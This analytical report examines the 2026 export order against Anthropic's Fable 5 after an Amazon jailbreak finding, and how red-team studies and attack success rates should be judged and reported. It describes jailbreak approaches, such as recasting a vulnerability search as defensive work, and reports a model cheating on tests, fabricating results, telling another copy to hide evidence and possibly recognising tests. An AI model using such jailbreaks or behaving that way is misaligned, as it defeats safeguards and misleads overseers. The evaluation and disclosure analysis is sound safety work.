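The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, before Fable came out, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls after Anthropic widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also names suspected Chinese access as a motive. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about Fable. If these reports are right, the jailbreak finding seemed to justify controls that some officials already wanted, so those officials had less reason to ask how much it proved.

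### What did Amazon's report show?

The public had to judge the report from other people's descriptions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government hadn't published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Journalists obtained the letter within days, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

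The most useful description of the report came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first program for paying outsiders who find security flaws. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied with a request for ordinary defensive work on the same code. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

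Moussouris concluded that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. In her view the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and trying to fix it would only make the model worse at defense.

In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) covered the shutdown on the night it happened. In a follow-up three days later, Kahn pointed out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. An attacker could use the same process to find weak points in somebody else's code, so the help isn't purely defensive, although the attacker would still have most of the work to do.

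Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. She says the company isn't paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026). She also has ties to the government, since she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Officials complained to Axios that the administration saw the company's expert as a "radical Democrat". That label has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly, and Anthropic's later account of it largely matches hers.

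Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only finding flaws. After the models returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable's classifiers are supposed to stop. Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, a category where it expects to allow many requests, and developing exploits as high-risk, which it expects to block. By that standard, most of what Amazon found was trivial, but the one demonstration looks like a real, if small, failure of the safeguards. Amazon's researchers couldn't have consulted the list in June because it wasn't public yet.

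### Other jailbreak claims from that week

Readers who followed the story on social media probably saw a different jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how, soon after the launch, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that talking the model out of a refusal doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

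The first of those objections shows how rerouting can make a service confusing to test. Fable sends risky questions to Opus 4.8, so Opus may have written the alarming answers a tester collects, although SecurityWeek doesn't say which model wrote the disputed answers. None of the accounts of the government's decision cites these screenshots as a reason for it.

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on launch day that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as saying that within hours they had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task carried out with software tools. SiliconANGLE suggested that this jailbreak led to the order, but also cited the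 Wall Street Journal's report that Amazon's finding had alarmed the Commerce Department. Later accounts agree that Amazon's finding led to the order.

Judging by the public descriptions, AISI's result was the more worrying of the two, because its testers made openly malicious requests and got answers. The result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement three days later that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". Perhaps Anthropic didn't consider the answers useful enough to count as harmful. Its claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was consistent with what Davies wrote, but readers would have learned more if Anthropic had mentioned what AISI had achieved.

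### How the restrictions ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, though the government eventually settled for much less. No developer can currently offer such guardrails, and AISI had bypassed those on every system it tested.

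On 26 June the government let a limited set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement.

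CAISI, the government's AI testing center, checked the safeguards before that happened, but its part in the story comes secondhand. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected an earlier round of changes as not good enough. Both statements may be accurate, since safeguards can be very strong in general and still leave open the hole that officials had asked the company to close. But neither comes with a number of attacks, a success rate or a description of the test. CAISI had a reason to keep quiet. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials had reportedly told it early in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. (It did publish one on GLM-5.2 later that summer.)

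If Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion of the original safeguards correctly, the government's own testers thought highly of the version that the government had forced offline. This evidence would be stronger if CAISI had published its opinion itself.

### What "over 99%" refers to

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only that technique, so it could be true even if a different attack on Fable succeeded far more often. Anthropic also didn't say how many attempts it measured or which requests they involved.

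Some coverage left out this restriction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the new system "detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy", which sounds like a defense against jailbreaks in general.

Even with this one technique, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would get through at least once about 63% of the time. The practical risk is probably lower. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a long run of blocked requests might attract the company's attention.

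Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. It didn't publish a rate, but because attacks are so rare, even a low one could mean many innocent requests blocked for each attack stopped. If 100 out of a million coding requests used Amazon's technique, and the classifier stopped 99 of them but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, it would block about 5,000 innocent requests, or roughly 50 for every attack it stopped. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, if blocking it counts as a fix. But she correctly predicted that the fix would hinder defenders, and in a July post she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

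### The comparison each side made

Anthropic compared Fable with other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, all found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested also reproduced the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. On this evidence, an attacker could have gotten the same help from a cheaper model without a bypass.

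Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to benefit from the result. But the claim would be easy to refute, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have tried the same flaws on GPT-5.5 in an afternoon. About 100 security professionals also argued in an open letter that other models could do similar work. They know the field, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so the letter can't confirm what was in it.

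This comparison makes the new safeguard look odd. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find every flaw in Amazon's report. For flaws of that difficulty, the safeguard mostly changes which Claude model finds them. It would matter only for flaws that Fable can find and Opus can't.

One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Officials were worried about everything Fable might do if its safeguards failed, and GPT-5.5 couldn't match that even with no safeguards. The blogger thezvi thinks there was no real jailbreak, but in *The Once And Future Fable #3* he illustrates the officials' best argument with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, hurting nobody but still on the loose.

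Amazon's test couldn't settle whether the jailbreak technique could unlock abilities unique to Mythos. It used flaws that weaker models could also find, and a test that every model passes can't show what the strongest one is capable of. Anthropic was therefore justified in saying that the report hadn't exposed any such abilities, but it couldn't infer from the same flaws that the technique never would. The officials' fear could have been correct, but nothing in the public descriptions of the report supported it.

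thezvi also proposed an experiment that could have answered the question. Take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. Ask people who don't know where the flaw is to attack the software using Fable and the reported technique, and ask others to try with the two weaker models. If the Fable group does clearly better, the safeguards have failed in the way officials feared. A failure would be less conclusive, since a cleverer version of the technique might still work, but it would have made an emergency order hard to defend. Anthropic's account of 30 June describes no test like this.

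### Was the order reasonable on what officials knew?

On the Friday afternoon, officials knew that a major company with deep technical expertise had got past the safeguards on a model whose developer called its abilities dangerous. The NSA had looked at the finding, and several other companies had called. Officials didn't know how far the bypass went, and it was reasonable to ask Anthropic to pause Fable for a few days while somebody found out. The model was three days old and users could go back to Opus 4.8, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Even thezvi thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case, though he says so on political grounds and considers the government's technical claim nonsense.

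The order itself is much harder to defend. It applied until further notice, with no set date for reviewing the evidence. It covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, so it took a defensive tool away from people repairing important software. Its terms restricted foreigners, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, so the restriction made sense only as a way to force the model offline for everyone. The order also affected allies. SiliconANGLE quotes Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complaining that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

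The case for the order also weakened with time. Uncertainty can excuse a hasty decision, but from that Friday evening Anthropic was saying publicly that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and officials had the means to check. If the claim was true, the report gave them no reason to treat Fable differently from models they were leaving alone. If it was false, they could have said so and defended the order. Instead the controls stayed in place for 18 days and ended with a filter against one technique.

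Officials could reply that Anthropic took the flaw seriously only once the order was in force, and that the company has since promised government testers earlier access. That may well be true, but it is an argument for government leverage over developers, and it would apply even if Amazon's report had been worthless.

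## What can one study establish about a model's safety as a whole?

People who argue about a red-team result, as Anthropic and the White House did over Claude Fable 5, often defend claims of quite different strength. Four of these claims are worth distinguishing.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can fail in this way | One confirmed example |
| It fails at a given rate under this protocol | A defined set of requests, a proper sample from it, a fixed number of attempts, and a judge with known error rates |
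| It fails more often than another model | The same evidence for both models, under comparable conditions, and a gap too large for chance |
| It is unsafe overall | Evidence on every kind of harm that matters, in the setting where people will use the model, and a standard for how much risk is acceptable |

### The GAO tests

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on covert tests from that spring. GAO staff tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They gave two platforms a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two a scenario about attacking the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and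 each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours.

GAO's study is hard to fault as proof that these safeguards can fail. The developers didn't know about the tests, so they couldn't prepare for them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of those experts commanded a bomb squad in a major metropolitan area. Few attack success rates (ASRs) are based on the judgment of someone so well qualified. Outsiders have to trust GAO because it keeps the prompts secret, but it doesn't sell guardrails that the results could help promote.

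GAO tested each platform only once, so the results give almost no information about how often the safeguards fail. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one try is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. If the four platforms were equally vulnerable, four successes in four tries would narrow the range to roughly 40% to 100%, so a similar team might still fail more often than it succeeds.

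It also isn't obvious whether to count prompts or investigations. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, which classed about a third of the replies as benign, a third as refusals and a third as redirections toward something less harmful. By that count, the attack success rate per prompt was close to 0%. The rate per investigation was 100%, since GAO's Kevin Walsh said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after". Both counts could be right if the plan combined answers that each looked harmless. The company may also have classed some harmful replies as benign.

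Nobody can use these tests to rank the four platforms either, because all of them failed, GAO replaced their names with letters, and they didn't all face the same scenario. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. Even if some platforms had passed, that would have helped little, since a model that gives in half the time has an even chance of passing a single test.

An earlier test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, comes closer to supporting a rate of unsafe replies and a comparison between chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that testers posed as 13-year-olds and collected more than 700 replies from ten chatbots. The test used 18 scenarios about planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance"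 about 75% of the time. Perplexity did so in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. With about 70 replies per chatbot, that gap is about two replies, which is too small to justify preferring Meta AI.

Claude's result is harder to attribute to chance. It discouraged violence in 76% of its replies, while the average across all ten chatbots was 12%. If each chatbot gave the same number of replies, the other nine averaged about 5%. But a few months later Claude, probably in a newer version, also gave GAO's investigators an attack plan. A chatbot can be far better than others at discouraging a teenager and still comply with professionals who persist for hours.

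Walsh told reporters that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous". Four failures out of four are good evidence for that conclusion, but much weaker evidence for a verdict on any one model. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring, and only a new test could show whether the improvements would stop the same investigators.

### Safe in what respect?

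In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, was among the best models on one safety test and the worst on another. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks and found none for Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists it as one of two models that "held against every attack we ran". A month earlier, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, had tested Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

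METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol's interim submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests of its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. R&D World quotes OpenAI's admission in its safety document that the model had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

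METR's tests involved no attacker. The instructions were harmless, but the model did something the person giving them wouldn't have wanted. Safeguards that refuse harmful requests can't prevent this. FAR.AI measured how well Sol resists misuse by other people, while METR's finding concerns how Sol itself behaves as an agent, and a model can do well on one but not the other. METR cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol might cheat more or less often in a different set-up.

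The harm a failure could do also depends on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as "High" capability, a category in the company's risk framework, for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. A jailbreak of Sol and a jailbreak of a small model from 2023 each count as one success in a table of results, but only the Sol jailbreak is likely to be much use to a skilled hacker.

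Bad conduct can make capability hard to measure. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Sol, the estimate depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
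| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

Safety also depends on the deployment setting, meaning who uses the model, what it can access and who monitors it. Cheating on software tasks matters little to someone who uses Sol to plan dinners, but it is a serious problem for a company that installs the code Sol writes without reading it. Safeguards that suit the public can be too strict for specialists. For example, The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak.

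Even one kind of risk may need several studies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has separate analyses for whether training may be hiding worse misbehavior, whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of the three covers misuse by outsiders.

One serious flaw can be enough to reasonably call a model unsafe, just as a car without brakes is unsafe however good its airbags are. If a company decides in advance that no model that conceals its mistakes will get access to its servers, one sound study showing that a model does this could rule it out. That decision would depend on the company's standard and the job it had in mind, as well as the study's finding. A different company could accept the same finding and still use the model to summarize meetings.

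### Why a good score isn't proof of safety

The car comparison works in only one direction, since good brakes don't make a car safe. Sol's result on FAR.AI's leaderboard alone gave no hint of the cheating. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* itself calls the result "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI also publishes a minimum standard based on attacks that other developers' models already withstand. Falling short of it is informative because defenses against those attacks exist, but meeting it shows only that the model withstands those attacks.

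Ruling out rare failures also takes a very large number of tests. Even if 1,000 red-team attempts all fail, a service that receives a million such attempts a year could still let through nearly 3,000. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million attempts succeed, a tester would need about three million failed attempts in a row.

METR finds Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported them and would probably have noticed worse ones too. METR might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. Sol already reasoned about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

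Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of good behavior if badly behaved models can recognize the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models behave badly when they think nobody is checking. If these 100 can't recognize a test, 10 of them pass by luck, along with 855 of the 900 well-behaved models. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being a bad one. If the bad models can recognize most tests and 80 bad models pass, that chance is about 9%, only slightly lower than the 10% before testing.

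METR's position can look unfair to developers, because both faults and their absence count against a model. It makes sense only if testers also know why the faults went away. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to keep its intentions out of that reasoning. A drop in visible cheating would be more reassuring if the developer had avoided such training. METR says checking this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

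### How far should one alarming study move a reader?

Nearly every model will fail some test. GAO wrote in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a year before releasing its results, that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. The Next Web reports that attack success rates in Cisco's 2026 test of 15 models ranged from 8% to 88%, so even the most resistant model sometimes failed. News that a model failed a test is therefore less informative than it seems, and how much less depends on how often such news appears about models that are no worse than the rest.

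Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship. Let $W$ mean that the model is weaker than its peers and $A$ mean that an alarming study about it appears. Then

$$P(W \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(A \mid W)\,P(W) + P(A \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

Suppose a reader initially thinks that a new model has a 30% chance of being weaker than its peers, and that a weaker model has a 90% chance of attracting an alarming study. Both percentages are invented, as are the two rates for other models in the table. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such models.

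| | Other models attract alarming studies 40% of the time | Other models attract them 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming studies about the 300 weaker models | 270 | 270 |
| Alarming studies about the 700 others | 280 | 35 |
| Chance that a model with an alarming study is weaker | 270 / 550 = 49% | 270 / 305 = 89% |

The same headline should leave the reader undecided in one case and fairly convinced in the other. The reader's starting belief also matters, since someone who began at 10% would end at 20% or 67%.

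A careful method can keep a study's chance of a false alarm down to 5%, but selective news coverage can raise the share of false alarms among the results readers see. If ten teams test a model independently and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one raises it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the press covers only the team with the bad news, readers are back near the undecided case. If they also learned that the other nine teams found nothing, they could conclude that the model is almost certainly not weaker than its peers, provided the tests were independent and each had a 90% chance of catching a weaker model.

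All four platforms in GAO's tests produced a plan, so a platform seems about as likely to fail them whether or not it is weaker than the others. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that Grok, for example, was weaker than its rivals should still think the chance is 30%. But the tests ought to change people's minds about what chatbots in general will do for a determined attacker.

Several noisy studies can make up for the lack of a careful one. With false alarms at 40%, a second independent study that agreed with the first would raise the probability that the model is weaker than its peers from 49% to 68%. A third would raise it to 83%, and a fourth to 92%. Even 92% wouldn't show that the model is unsafe, because the weakest of ten excellent models might be acceptable. Ranking above its peers wouldn't show that a model is safe either, since all ten might be poor.

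### The case for acting on one study

There is a good argument against waiting for better evidence. A developer has to block every way past its safeguards because an attacker needs only one. One confirmed way in is therefore enough reason for those responsible for a dangerous system to start repairs, whatever the attack success rate. Better evidence also takes time, and misuse continues in the meantime. GAO ran its tests in the spring, but the public didn't learn the results until November. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings.

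A simple rule captures this argument. Let $p$ be the probability that the suspected weakness is real, $L$ the harm to expect if it is real and nobody acts, $e$ the share of that harm that acting would prevent, and $C$ the cost of acting. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pL$. Acting costs $C$ plus whatever harm still gets through, so it is the better choice when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL$$

Subtracting $p(1-e)L$ from both sides leaves $C < p\,e\,L$. If $H = eL$ is the harm that acting would avoid, the rule is to act when

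$$pH > C \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose a week's pause would cost the developer and its users $20 million, and would avoid an expected $50 million of harm if the model really is weaker than its peers. The pause is then justified if the probability that the model is weaker exceeds 20/50, or 40%. Before any study, that probability is 30%, so the expected benefit of a pause is $15 million, which is less than its cost. After one alarming study of the noisier kind, the probability rises to 49% and the expected benefit to about $24.5 million, so an official should order the pause. But the model is still slightly more likely than not to be no weaker than its peers, so the evidence wouldn't support an announcement that it is unsafe.

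The decision to pause the model depends on costs as well as evidence, so it can differ from the verdict on the model's safety. If hospitals relied on the model and a week without it cost $60 million, a pause would be worth only about $44 million even at 89%. It wouldn't be justified, although the cost of a pause wouldn't make the model any safer.

Governments can take precautions without first declaring a model unsafe. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that safety evaluations could come first, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI complied by giving access to a small group of trusted partners, but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. That is a reasonable complaint about $C$, the burden of taking a precaution, since small burdens add up if they apply to every release.

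The harm avoided, $H$, is easy to overestimate because it includes only harm that the pause would prevent, and attackers can switch to another chatbot. If three-quarters of them did, the $50 million in the example would fall to $12.5 million, and no probability could justify a $20 million pause. GAO got plans from all four platforms and said the information in them wasn't new, so pausing one of the four on that evidence would probably have achieved little.

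Nobody can measure $H$ precisely either, and a large enough guess will justify almost anything. Someone who put the avoidable harm at $50 billion could defend the same pause on a probability of 0.04%, which takes little more than a rumor to support. It helps to check whether the same numbers would have justified a pause before the study came out. If so, the study isn't the reason for acting, and the argument applies to every similar model.

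More careful studies would make the rule work better. With the invented numbers, an official who paused all 550 models with alarming studies would spend $11 billion to avoid $13.5 billion of harm, a net gain of $2.5 billion. If the false alarm rate fell to 5%, the official would pause only 305 models and avoid the same harm for $6.1 billion, raising the net gain to $7.4 billion.

A pause also gives another team time to test the model, though the order on Fable 5 set no date for such a test. Suppose a second, independent study with the same error rates as the noisier kind arrives at the end of the week. If it is also alarming, the probability rises to 68%, and pausing for another week is worth $34 million, more than the $20 million cost. If it finds nothing alarming, the probability falls to about 14%, and another week is worth only $7 million, so the official should lift the pause.

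## How should such a finding be reported and checked?

A second team can test an alarming result quickly only if the first team wrote down what it did, and many teams don't. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed published work and found that definitions of the attack success rate are often ambiguous, and that researchers often leave the calculation out of the code they release. They ran new experiments because the existing logs weren't good enough to reanalyze. Readers usually can't fix such problems afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records.

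### A reporting standard

Their paper ends with four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare ASRs:

1. Define what the test is measuring, for example with a threat model.
2. Compare only quantities that are alike, and that would support the conclusion if they differed.
3. Check that a model which complied with the prompts really would be doing something undesirable.
4. Measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method, and correct for them where they differ much.

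The first recommendation isn't enough without the third. A tester could define a harmful reply as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". That definition is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote for researchers who compare rates. A journalist or a buyer also needs to know when the test took place, who paid for it and how much of the result could be due to luck. The table covers what both groups need.

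| Item | What the tester should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the model can fail, fails at some rate, or fails more than a named rival | Each claim needs different evidence |
| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have | An expert's success rate may not apply to a casual user |
| Prompts | Their source, how the tester chose them, and results by category | They determine which harms the rate covers |
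| Attempts and budget | The maximum number of attempts per prompt, when the attack stops, and the cost in money and hours | More attempts raise the rate |
| Judge | What counts as a success, and the judge's error rates on each model | Uneven errors can create a gap between equal models |
| Comparators and settings | Why the tester chose these models, and which filters and settings each one had | A filter on one model can decide the ranking |
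| Version and date | The exact model version and the days of testing | Developers change hosted models without renaming them |
| Intervals | Raw counts and a 95% confidence interval | Small gaps may be chance |
| Benign controls | The share of similar harmless requests that each model refused | A model that refuses everything scores 0% |
| Funding and interests | Who paid, what the tester sells, and whether the developer could veto anything | Interests can affect what a team tests and publishes |
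| Limits | What the test left out, and the tempting conclusion it doesn't support | Journalists rarely add a caveat that nobody gave them |

Most of this can be reported in a few sentences without helping attackers. For example, if an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, a tester with 50 prompts can publish how many attempts each prompt took to succeed. Readers can then calculate the ASR for any number of attempts. If ten prompts took one attempt and another 20 took between two and ten, the ASR is 20% with one attempt and 60% with ten. A list like this from Cisco would have shown whether its attacks on DeepSeek R1 worked on the first attempt or only after 200.

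The tester should also send every prompt unaltered, to show what the attack added. MLCommons does this in its jailbreak benchmark, which starts with 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories, sent as an ordinary user would send them. If a model complies with 20 of 100 prompts before the attack and 60 after it, the attack added 40, but a report that gives only the 60% makes the attack look responsible for all 60. Chouldechova and colleagues think a new attack should also have to beat the unaltered prompt when both get the same number of attempts.

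Measuring the judge's error rate takes the most work, because people have to read replies from every model. A small team that can't do this could still publish its counts, as long as it doesn't rank the models.

A team claiming only that a failure is possible can leave out the sampling, comparators and intervals, but it still needs to report the model version, the date, the attacker's access and a model reply that a qualified person has checked. Requiring the full list for every finding would delay warnings that are already sound.

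Some testers already follow parts of the standard. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, covers much of the list. Gray Swan prints the unit next to each result on its public tracker. For chemical and biological misuse, the unit is the "chance of a break within one attempt". For cheating by agents, it is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This small step keeps readers from comparing the two percentages as if they measured the same thing.

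### Where to send a finding

A developer should have a chance to fix a jailbreak before the public reads about it, but a researcher may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had any concrete route for jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

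The routes that do exist can make a finding impossible to check. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal even jailbreaks that have been fixed, unless the company consents. Secrecy protects the public before a fix, but afterward it mostly protects the company's reputation, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue. It could also distort the public record, because a developer could announce that a model had survived a month of attacks while the people who broke it the month before were barred from saying so.

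After the government's order, Anthropic set up a program with better terms for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without signing such an agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

Longpre and Appel (2025) had called for broader changes more than a year earlier in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of a paper with 34 authors. Many researchers don't report the flaws they find, and others tell only one developer when the flaw affects several. The paper proposes a standard flaw report, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith researchers, bounties, and a coordination center that would pass each report to everyone affected.

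Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse, which would also grade each jailbreak, give developers a limited time to fix it, and publish how long each one took. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done comparable work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. Both have a stake in the proposal, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored. But the proposal has a good precedent, and in July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities made a start on it by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT center's process, though developers don't have to take part.

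### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A report of a jailbreak can describe anything from a rude poem to a working cyberattack. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, classifies jailbreaks by scope, but severity also depends on what the model can do once jailbroken. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may matter less than a narrow one that exposes a single dangerous ability.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for findings that are merely informational, CJS-4 is for critical ones, and the three levels between them stand for low, medium and high severity. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

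- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth of capability gain is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
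- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it because no fix is expected soon, or because the jailbreak combines with another one to do more damage.

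Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

In an invented case that falls in between, a researcher spends four months on a jailbreak that gets a model to find a serious flaw in one widely used email server. No scanner or other model can find the flaw. The jailbreak works about once in 30 tries, and the researcher tells only the developer. The table tracks the finding over time.

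| Axis | On the day of the report | After someone posts the jailbreak | After ordinary scanners can detect the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not scored |
| Result | Well short of the highest total | A higher total | CJS-0 |

This finding has two zeros, so its total is too low to start at CJS-4, the level for the highest totals. But the grader would have good grounds to raise its level, because Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so. The final level therefore depends on the grader's judgment as well as the total. It also depends on the date, as Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before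 then would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today.

If the scores on each axis are added together, a jailbreak that offers little help but is public, broad and easy to use can outscore a secret one that offers expert help, even though the secret one could leak at any time. Graders' power to raise a level is a sensible workaround, if they use it.

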